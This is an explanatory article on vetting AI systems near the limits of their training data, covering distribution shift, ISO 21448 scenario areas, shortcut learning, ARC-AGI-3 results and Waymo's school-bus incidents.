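# Edge-case vetting of AI systems: testing behaviour near the limits of training data

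## What is an edge case, and where do the limits of training data lie?

An edge case is a rare situation at or near the boundary of what an AI system's developers designed and trained it to handle. Edge-case vetting means finding edge cases the system may meet, testing it on them, and judging what the results justify. Makers of self-driving vehicles have done the most of this work, because their systems have to handle whatever is on the road and can kill people, but medical software and language models present the same difficulty.

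For example, a car may use a camera and a model to read traffic signs. Its developers trained the model on labelled photographs in which stop signs and speed limits appear thousands of times. The European warning sign for an unguarded quay, which pictures a car tipping into water, appears in only a handful. The model may or may not have learned the sign from those few photographs, and its overall accuracy will be nearly the same either way.

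A passenger who has had a hundred uneventful trips knows almost nothing about what the car does at that sign, but still has to decide whether to watch the road. A regulator has to approve or refuse the car before anyone has counted how often such signs come up. Under a regulation that the United Nations (2026) circulated in draft in July, manufacturers would have to show, as UN News (2026) put it, that their system poses no unreasonable risk. If the car does go off the quay, the lawyers will argue over whether its maker could have found the weakness beforehand, because some product liability laws excuse a defect that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time.

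### Training, test and deployment data

Developers usually divide the examples they have collected into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back and use afterwards to measure how often the model is right. Deployment data is all the input the system receives once people use it, and it mostly arrives without correct answers to check against. Developers therefore have to use the test score to estimate performance in use, which works only on the assumption that training, test and deployment examples are all independent draws from one probability distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the "closed-world assumption" and points out that a system operating in the open world will violate it.

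If x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the correct answer, such as the name of the sign, the distribution of examples factors as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x). Here p(x) describes how often each kind of input turns up, and p(y|x) describes which answer is right for a given input. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use, and it can occur in either factor.

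In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. The example in Hodge and colleagues is a vision model trained only on daytime images that then has to work at night. The images are darker, but a quay sign still means a quay. Weather can cause the same kind of shift, and so can hardware (a camera that has started to blur) or a software mistake, such as a temperature module that works in Celsius inside a system that works in Fahrenheit.

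A concept shift leaves p(x) alone and changes p(y|x). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the case of a word that used to signal a negative opinion until people took it up as slang for something good. The sentences look the same and the right reading of them has flipped. Drivers know a version of this: in most of the United States a red light permits a right turn after a stop, and in New York City it does not unless a sign says so. The distinction has practical weight. After a covariate shift the old labels are still correct and the developers need photographs taken at night. After a concept shift some of the old labels are wrong, and more data of the old kind makes matters worse. (There is also label shift, in which the mix of answers changes, for instance because a new class of sign has come into use.)

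Gaps can also arise without a shift. Suppose the quay sign appears in one road photograph in 100,000, and the developers draw 10,000 training photographs at random from the roads on which the car will drive. The chance that none of them shows the sign is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90 per cent. In that case, the model has had no example of the sign to learn from, even though the closed-world assumption holds exactly. A bigger test set would do little to reveal the problem, because getting every quay sign wrong lowers the model's accuracy by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

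One gap of that size might be tolerable, but there is a long tail of situations that are rare individually but not collectively. If there are a thousand kinds and each comes up once in ten million kilometres, a car will encounter one about every 10,000 kilometres, which is less than many private cars cover in a year. Rarity also depends on the total distance driven. Something that happens once in ten million kilometres will probably never happen to a given driver, but a fleet that covers that distance every day can expect it daily. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, cites a definition of "rare" that takes this into account. Under that definition, a situation is rare if it will happen often enough to be a problem for a fully deployed fleet, yet nobody wrote it down during design.

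### Rare, unfamiliar, out of bounds, dangerous

Engineers do not agree on what to call these situations. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), another survey, found no unified definition. It reports a proposal under which an edge case has one parameter at its limit, such as very heavy rain, while a corner case is an unusual combination of parameters that are each within their normal range, such as a low sun, a wet road and faded lane markings. The 2021 review reports a different rule that reserves "edge case" for combinations that are both uncommon and novel. Much of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably, so the choice between them matters little.

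Terms such as "edge case" tend to blur four properties that are important to distinguish. A situation is *rare* if it seldom occurs in the world. An input is *out-of-distribution* if it is unlike what the training data represents. Whether a situation is *outside the operational design domain* depends on the document that specifies that domain. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines the domain as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function" (ISO, 2022), which may include places, times, weather and the vehicle's own speed. Whether a situation is *dangerous* depends on what the system does in it and who is nearby.

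Any of these can occur without the others. Night makes up about half of all hours, but it is out-of-distribution for a model trained only on daytime images. A clear motorway on a sunny day is a familiar input, but it is outside the domain of a system whose maker specified it for city streets. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives the example of an aircraft suddenly entering the camera's view, which is unpredictable but in most cases irrelevant to driving. Common situations can also be dangerous. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) describe edge cases as statistical outliers on the boundary of the design domain, but they use "critical" for scenarios that carry a safety risk, which can be either typical scenarios or edge cases.

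Hodge, Paterson and Habli draw the world, the domain and the model as nested regions. The largest, W, is everything the system could encounter. W contains C, the operational design domain. C contains M, the part of the domain that the model has learned to represent, and M has holes in it, which they label B. Three of the signs in the table are theirs, and the stop sign was added to fill the remaining row.

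| Region | Traffic sign | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| In W, outside C | A Chinese sign, for a car built for the European market | The maker never specified it |
| In C, outside M | A rare European sign, present in only a few training images | Too little data for the model to learn it |
| In M | An ordinary stop sign in daylight | The model has learned it |
| In B, a hole in M | A sign the model failed to learn because the developers tuned training for the best overall score | The learning fell short |

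The regions need different treatment. More photographs should help with the rare European sign but may do nothing for the sign in B, where the fault lies in the model's structure or its training. For the Chinese sign, the maker can widen the domain or keep the car out of China. The maker of a fully automated car has no such choice, because the car's domain is the whole world and C equals W.

The 2025 review calls region B out-of-distribution with respect to the model, but a few pages later describes it as in-distribution data that cause wrong inferences. If "out-of-distribution" means unlike the training data, the later description is better, and a model can get an input wrong even when the input is familiar by every measure of the data. This matters for definitions that rest on data alone. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) places corner cases in the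 thinly populated regions of the training data, so, as the paper notes, a case stops being a corner case once developers add it to the data. The car may still handle that case wrongly, and only testing the car can show whether it does.

A European Union regulation on driver-assistance systems, available on the EUR-Lex law database, states that an automated driving system can by definition manage all situations "reasonably expected" within its domain without further input from the driver. Encountering a quay sign beside a European harbour is surely one of those situations, so the system should be able to handle it even if the developers had few photographs of such signs.

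### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers hazards that older safety standards left aside, in which a car does something dangerous even though nothing in it has broken. The standard calls the cause a functional insufficiency. Either the specification has a gap (ISO's own example is an uncommon road sign that nobody included) or the technology falls short, as with a sensor with too short a range. An insufficiency can remain harmless until a triggering condition activates it. In another of ISO's examples, a car on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the weak classification, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake.

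The standard sorts scenarios, which describe how a situation unfolds over time, by whether the designers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a report for the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains the four resulting areas as they appear in the standard's 2019 forerunner. Area 1 holds known scenarios that the system handles safely, and Area 2 holds known scenarios that it does not. Area 3 holds unsafe scenarios that the designers have not thought of. Area 4 holds scenarios that they have not thought of but that the system would handle safely, and the process does not look for these.

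Vetting moves scenarios between the areas. Some lane-centring systems, for example, follow the vehicle ahead when lane markings are missing. While reviewing the categories US officials use to record fatal crashes, Becker and colleagues noticed that such a system could also follow a swerving vehicle. For a design team that had missed this, the scenario would now move from Area 3 to Area 2. The report suggests checking the leading vehicle's path against nearby landmarks. The scenario reaches Area 1 only after the manufacturer has built in this or a similar measure and shown that it works. A manufacturer can also restrict the system's use so that the scenario no longer comes up.

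Both unsafe areas have to shrink. If a scenario stays in Area 2, the maker is selling a car with a danger it knows about, and if one stays in Area 3, the public may discover the danger first. Engineers can test a known scenario directly, varying it until they find the point at which the system stops failing. Nobody can write a test for a scenario nobody has imagined, so for Area 3 the standard recommends exploration on real roads and long-term testing with fleets, according to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*.

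The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that Area 3 is unlikely ever to be empty. The scenarios that remain in it contribute to the residual risk, which is the risk left after safety measures are in place. Under the standard, manufacturers should show that this risk is acceptably low. The number of scenarios in an area is a poor guide to its risk, because ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A thousand unsafe scenarios that almost never occur may matter less than one that occurs every week. Manufacturers could therefore remove many scenarios from Area 3, starting with the easiest to find, and still leave most of the risk in place.

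The search also extends past the edge of the design domain. Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard's hazard analysis is explicitly not limited to it, and the reason is easy to see in one of ISO's examples of misuse: a driver switches on a highway function in a city, and the car does not react to a stop sign. The maker never meant the function to work there, but could have foreseen that somebody would try. (ISO has a second edition in preparation, which will replace the 2022 text.)

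### Why the boundary is harder to draw for language models

A carmaker can look through its own training images and write down a design domain. Outsiders testing a general-purpose language model have neither the training data nor a written design domain. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers of large general-purpose models on what they disclose, found that training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the later edition added indicators and companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

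Even if developers disclosed all their training data, it would be hard to say what lies outside it, because such a model has no single training distribution. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then on examples of instructions and good responses, then on human preferences between answers. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) therefore defines "out-of-distribution" separately for each stage. An input x is out-of-distribution for stage k if it is improbable under that stage's data, for instance if its probability falls below a threshold τ_k. It is out-of-distribution for the whole model if it is out-of-distribution for at least one stage relevant to the task. A medical question in a minor language could be common in the first body of text and absent from every later stage, so there is no simple yes or no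 answer to whether it is "in the training data". When the first stage's data is hidden, as it often is, an outsider could not compute the answer anyway.

Researchers who want a clean edge case have to build one. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes. The model read the text character by character, so a misspelling could not also change how the text split into word fragments. They then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words, and could vary the distribution shift by changing that share. This worked because they knew what the model had not read. Nobody outside the company knows this about a commercial model, and typos would not work as a test for a model trained on the open web, because it would already have seen many of them.

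The other missing boundary is the design domain, the range of uses and conditions a system is meant for. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that without one, the number of possible applications makes the risk of general-purpose models intractable to evaluate. Developers do test their models for particular dangers, but without a list of intended uses, nobody can work out what share of them the tests have covered. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from driving and writing one for each application. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise discharge letters, for example, could specify which departments, languages and letter lengths are permitted. It would then know which letters are out of bounds, but not which of the permitted ones are unlike anything in the model's training data.

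## Why do AI systems fail on unfamiliar inputs, and when do they cope?

The usual way of training a model puts almost no constraint on what it does with a letter unlike any it has learned from. A model is a function f with adjustable numbers θ, often billions of them. Its developers collect n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, and run a program that searches for the θ with the lowest average error:

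R(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The sum covers only the n training inputs, so two models that agree on those inputs have the same training error, however much they differ elsewhere. When the input is a single number, we can easily construct such a pair by starting with any f that fits the data and adding c · (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ). The extra term is zero at every training input, so the new function fits exactly as well as the old one. For any other point, we can choose c to give the new function any value we like there.

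Real models do much better than this suggests, because training does not pick at random among the functions that fit. The structure of the network and the search procedure favour some functions over others, often smoother or simpler ones, and close to the training examples these usually give the right answer. Developers check this with the held-out test set, but that also measures an average. Let A be an unusual kind of input that makes up a fraction ε of the data. Then

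overall error = (1 − ε) · (error on the rest) + ε · (error on A)

Suppose one training photograph in a thousand shows a road at night, and the model gets 90 per cent of those wrong and 2 per cent of the others. Its test error is 2.1 per cent. If a car using the model then does a fifth of its driving at night, the error rate rises to 19.6 per cent, even though the model has not changed. The same arithmetic applies to training. A change to the parameters θ that made the model get every night photograph wrong would still lower the average error if it improved accuracy on the rest by slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point.

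Developers can give rare cases more weight in the sum, but only if they have examples of them. Hodge and colleagues point out that some data in safety-critical work may be too expensive or too dangerous to collect.

### Shortcuts and ties

Often several rules fit the training data, and the model learns one its developers did not intend. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, called such a rule a shortcut if it works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did perfectly well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, they found that it had learned only where stars appear,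 not what they look like.

They also describe a model that predicted pneumonia from chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that radiographers place on the patient, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. An ordinary test set cannot reveal this kind of shortcut, because it comes from the same hospitals as the training data and the token is just as informative there.

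Even without an obvious shortcut in the data, training can produce models that perform almost equally well on ordinary tests but differ on unfamiliar inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies had the same structure and training data and differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test set, but about 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the images. The team found a similar spread in models that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

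They called this underspecification, meaning that the developers' requirements together do not determine which model training produces. A carmaker that retrains its sign reader with the same code and gets the same test score may have a model that behaves differently at the quay, so edge-case test results from the old model do not carry over to the new one.

### Confidence far from the data

A wrong answer does less harm if the model gives it low confidence, because a self-driving car, for example, can then slow down or hand over to a person. But ReLU networks, a common type, tend towards complete confidence as inputs get further from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* (2019).

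A ReLU is a unit that passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network built from such units cuts the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region the score for every class is a linear function of the input. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Since there are finitely many regions, αx eventually enters one and stays there. From then on the score for class k is

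z_k = α · (v_k · x) + a_k

with v_k and a_k fixed. Except in special cases, the gap between the best score and the next grows in proportion to α. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which depends only on the gaps. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 73 per cent, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995 per cent. Nothing in the derivation depends on the leading class being right.

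The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit. A faulty sensor can produce something close to that, but a photograph cannot, because each pixel has a maximum brightness. For images, the same paper describes a training method that penalises confidence on noise. It made the networks much less confident far from the data without reducing their ordinary accuracy. So developers can partly train away this default overconfidence.

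### How far accuracy falls

Even a small shift away from the training data can make a model fail more often. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, including the source of the photographs and the instructions to the people labelling them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. On a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, it fell by 3 to 15 points.

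Models kept nearly the same ranking on the new images, and each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of more than one point on the new one. This counts against what many people had suspected, that researchers were tuning their models to the old test sets after years of reuse, because the newest models should then have lost the most accuracy.

Part of the fall in accuracy came from the experiment itself. To match the difficulty of the original images, Recht's team used the share of human workers who agreed that a picture showed its class, estimated from only a few votes per picture. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that noise in those votes had made the new set harder than the old. After correction for this noise, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, a much smaller loss than the figure people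 usually quote.

The stable ordering suggested that ordinary accuracy might predict accuracy under shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this on photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras, among others. For many of the shifts the models lay close to a straight line after a rescaling:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

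where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If such a line held everywhere, vetting would be much cheaper. A tester could measure a few models on night images, fit a and b, and read off the rest. Miller and colleagues found exceptions, though, including some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and tissue slides from hospitals absent from the training data. The line is also compatible with the ties among D'Amour's 50 networks. It describes models whose accuracies range widely, and it can fit well while models with equal ordinary scores sit a few points above or below it.

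Newer work is less encouraging about rare cases. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched the standard shifted test sets and found groups of images on which models with better ordinary accuracy do worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. These groups sometimes amounted to more than half of the set. An average can hide such a group. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent on four-fifths of the shifted images and lowers it from 50 to 35 per cent on the remaining fifth. Overall accuracy under shift still rises from 58 to 67 per cent, but an edge-case tester needs to know about the drop on that fifth. A model that relies more on a shortcut would produce this result, since the shortcut helps wherever it still holds.

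### Reasoning outside the training distribution

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, might help language models avoid these problems by letting them reason through cases they have never seen. Zhao and colleagues tested this idea in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training small language models from scratch, as in the typo experiment on TinyStories.

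The tasks were puzzles on short strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet, and another shifts every letter along by one position in the string. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write out each step. On combinations from the training data, the models got every chain of steps exactly right. The researchers then tested a new combination of operations that the models had seen only in other combinations. The models got 0.01 per cent of these chains fully right, and none when an operation was itself new. They also did worse on strings of a new length and prompts in a new format. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution.

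The study's design is clean, and the models' performance collapsed almost completely. But these were tiny networks trained only on letter puzzles, and a person who had learned nothing but two letter puzzles might not do much better. A commercial model has seen thousands of kinds of procedure and may have learned something general about following a new one. The study cannot rule this out, because it varied the test tasks far more than the breadth of the training.

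Another result, which is easier to apply elsewhere, is that adding a very small number of examples of the new combination in a second round of training restored performance. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a wider training distribution and deny that the model had learned to generalise. The result is useful to developers who have found an edge case, since they may need only a few examples to fix it, but it doesn't help with edge cases that nobody has found.

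### Interpolation or extrapolation?

People often summarise such results by saying that models can interpolate between training examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them. Testing this claim requires knowing which test inputs lie beyond the training data, which has proved surprisingly hard to determine.

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran over 700 tests on models that predict properties of materials, such as their energy. In each test they withheld a whole class of material from training, such as every compound containing a particular element, or any element from a particular row or column of the periodic table, or every material with a particular type of crystal structure. The models did well on most of the tests, as did quite simple methods built from decision trees, even though most researchers would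 call a compound out-of-distribution if it contained an element absent from the training data.

The team then checked where the withheld materials fell in the space of features the models use to represent them. In most tests, they fell among the training data. A compound of an unseen element can closely resemble compounds of its neighbours in the periodic table, so predicting its energy only required interpolation. The tests on which the models did badly, such as those on compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, mostly involved materials outside the region the training data covered. For these materials, more data or longer training helped little and sometimes made predictions worse.

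A model trained on European traffic signs may well read a Chinese stop sign correctly, because that sign is also a red octagon. People would class it as a foreign sign, but the model may group inputs differently.

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use a purely geometric definition, under which a model interpolates only when an input is a weighted average of its training inputs. They argue that inputs with more than about a hundred dimensions almost never meet this condition, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. By that definition, models extrapolate on practically every image they classify correctly, so the definition can't be used to predict when they will fail.

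*Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025) goes to the other extreme. It reviews machine learning in density functional theory, a method for calculating the properties of atoms and molecules from how densely their electrons are spread. According to the review, whether a task was interpolation or extrapolation "is judged only after application", and the task counts as interpolation if the predictions are accurate. The review gives a physical reason to expect interpolation to cover a wide range of cases. The model's input is the electron density, which doesn't specify the kind of atom, so a molecule containing kinds of atom absent from the training data can still have familiar densities.

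Counting any success as interpolation is a reasonable convention for chemists who can check the answer afterwards, but it makes "models cannot extrapolate" true by definition. A regulator deciding whether to approve a car cannot wait to see how the model performs in use. Li's approach is more useful here because it looks at the features and yields a forecast that a test can prove wrong.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1 per cent to a full score

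The best evidence that models can cope with unfamiliar inputs comes from 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation runs tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and it described the games' design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so that general knowledge helps little.

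The foundation took more trouble over novelty than most test designers. It treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and still be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs joined together. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are hidden, and their designers deliberately gave them mechanics that mostly do not appear in the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished. (The claim that humans can solve all the games therefore means that somebody finished each one. It does not mean that a typical person finishes them all.)

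The AI's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human. If a typical person who finished a level took h actions and the AI took a, the AI scores (h/a)² on that level, with a cap to limit the reward for beating people. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game makes up a fifteenth of the total.

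In March the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, and the worst, xAI's Grok 4.20, scored 0.1. The scoring makes the results look slightly worse than they are, since a model that cleared the first level of every five-level game using three times as many actions as a human, and then got stuck, would score only about 0.7 per cent. Still, the models made almost no progress, and The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* that two of their successors, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1 per cent. The foundation's paper argued that such models' reasoning was tied to their existing knowledge, and that highly efficient adaptation remained well out of reach.

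ARC-AGI-3 stayed out of reach of AI systems for about five months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions and 99.9 per cent under more generous ones. Under the generous conditions, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games, and acknowledges that it did not. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results as of early December.

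| Model | Standard setup | Provider's own setup |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | – |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider's version also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, struggled to learn partly because the standard harness threw away its reasoning and cut off the older part of its history. Losing this information caused some of what looked like a failure to generalise.

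Memory alone can't explain the newer models' higher scores, however. Tripling Opus 4.6's score would have raised it only to 1.5 per cent, while the newer models reach 50 to 80 per cent in the standard setup.

### Broader coverage or better generalisation?

A model can come to handle an unfamiliar case in two ways. Developers can broaden its coverage by adding enough similar cases to the training data that the case is no longer unfamiliar, or the model can generalise better, working out the answer from what it has learned about other things. Both lower the error on A in the formula at the start, and the score is the same either way.

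Even a test with hidden questions can stop measuring how a model handles unfamiliar inputs if its training data covers enough similar questions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this probably happened to the foundation's two earlier tests, which used static puzzles on coloured grids. A developer has a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the solutions, and then trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the hidden puzzles closely resemble ones used in training, even if the exact grids are new. The puzzles represent each colour by a number, and the foundation's prompt gave Google's Gemini 3 only the numbers. The model still named the right colours in its reasoning, which suggests that it had seen many of these puzzles in training.

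The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder to cover this way, but a laboratory could generate thousands of similar games and train on them. The foundation's official ranking is meant to exclude systems prepared specially for the test, but an outsider who cannot see the training data has no good way to check whether a system was prepared like this.

Some of the evidence points towards generalisation. GPT-6 Astra had the same training in both harnesses, but its score rose by 37 points when it could keep its reasoning, so a large part of its success depended on what it found out during the game. This is consistent with its notes, in which it invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote programs to find its way through a maze with guards, to handle combat and moving patrols,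 and to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

Results from a system built on an open model support the same conclusion. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that the agent scored 75.56 per cent on the public ranking of the foundation's contest, with no training on the test games. The agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of rules it has confirmed and rules it has excluded. However, its developer built it for this contest, and one of the selected entries used a model with further training by trial and error.

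Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to write strategies into harnesses built around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With such a harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0 with or without it. The handcrafted advice was useless outside the games it covered, whereas Astra's near-perfect score extends across the hidden set. This is roughly what one would expect if the harnesses covered only particular games and Astra had generalised, but it does not rule out that Astra's training covered such games more thoroughly than harnesses based on three games could.

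Testing whether a model can generalise or has already seen similar inputs requires control over its training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on image models. Models trained on huge collections of web images had done remarkably well on drawings and other renditions of objects, which older models trained on photographs handled poorly. The researchers removed the renditions from a web collection, trained new models on the natural photographs that remained, and tested them on renditions. The new models lost much of the advantage, so much of it had come from renditions in the training data rather than from an ability to generalise.

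Nobody outside the laboratories can retrain GPT-6 Astra without anything resembling a game, and doing so would be very expensive even for OpenAI. For now, the ARC-AGI-3 results refute the claim that current models are helpless in environments they have not seen, but they do not show how much training on similar environments contributed.

For a single known edge case, such as a quayside sign showing a car tipping into water, it hardly matters whether the developers added photographs of the sign to the training data or the model worked out what the picture meant, as long as the car stops. The distinction matters for the scenarios in Area 3 of ISO 21448, the unsafe ones that the designers have not thought of. Designers can't deliberately add examples of those, so they have to rely on whatever the data happens to include and on the model's ability to generalise.

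It is uncertain how far the ability seen in the games would carry over to such scenarios. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the field's claims, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model was probably a genuine advance, but said the key unknown was how robust its new ability is. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, makes a related complaint that the November version solves extremely hard problems but often fails to grasp what its user wanted, a problem that cannot arise in the games because they have no user.

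The games also allow trial and error in a way that driving does not. They do not advance until the player moves, and many mistakes add only a few extra actions. Astra copes by trying actions and observing the results. A language model can do much the same when it writes software, if it has a test environment. A car approaching an unguarded quay at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so it cannot safely test what the sign means by driving on.

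## What has happened when deployed systems met unusual situations?

Investigators' reports show that many so-called edge cases were common situations in which a deployed AI system handled an ordinary requirement badly. The system's maker or the press often uses the term after a serious failure. The best-documented recent example concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and stopped school buses.

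American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has swung out its stop arm, a stop sign hinged to the side of the bus. They must stay stopped until the bus driver turns the signals off, because children may be crossing the road.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety driver approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away down the other side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, gave this account in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened its inquiry on 17 October. Waymo said the bus partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving and the car could not see the lights or the stop sign, according to *Regulators probe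 Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo's engineers found a cause in October. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road. This would help at an ordinary bus stop, but it is illegal at a school bus and could kill a child. The change to one part of the software had altered the effect of another, so good results from earlier versions did not show that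 the new version was safe.

Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. No vehicles had to be brought in, because Waymo owns them all and had already updated their software. The company attributed 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault and reported no collisions.

Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had been collecting footage from cameras on its buses. It wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply (Topka, 2025). Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that Waymo refused.

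The district also said the update had not worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, and CBT News reports another on 1 December. The November incidents are ambiguous, because a car that passed a bus on the 10th might not yet have received the update. The December incident happened two weeks after the last car was updated.

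Waymo went to Austin that month to collect data on the district's buses and their light patterns. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving along East Oltorf Street when an oncoming school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what followed from video. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee who advises the cars when the situation is unclear: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo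 and then the car behind it drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

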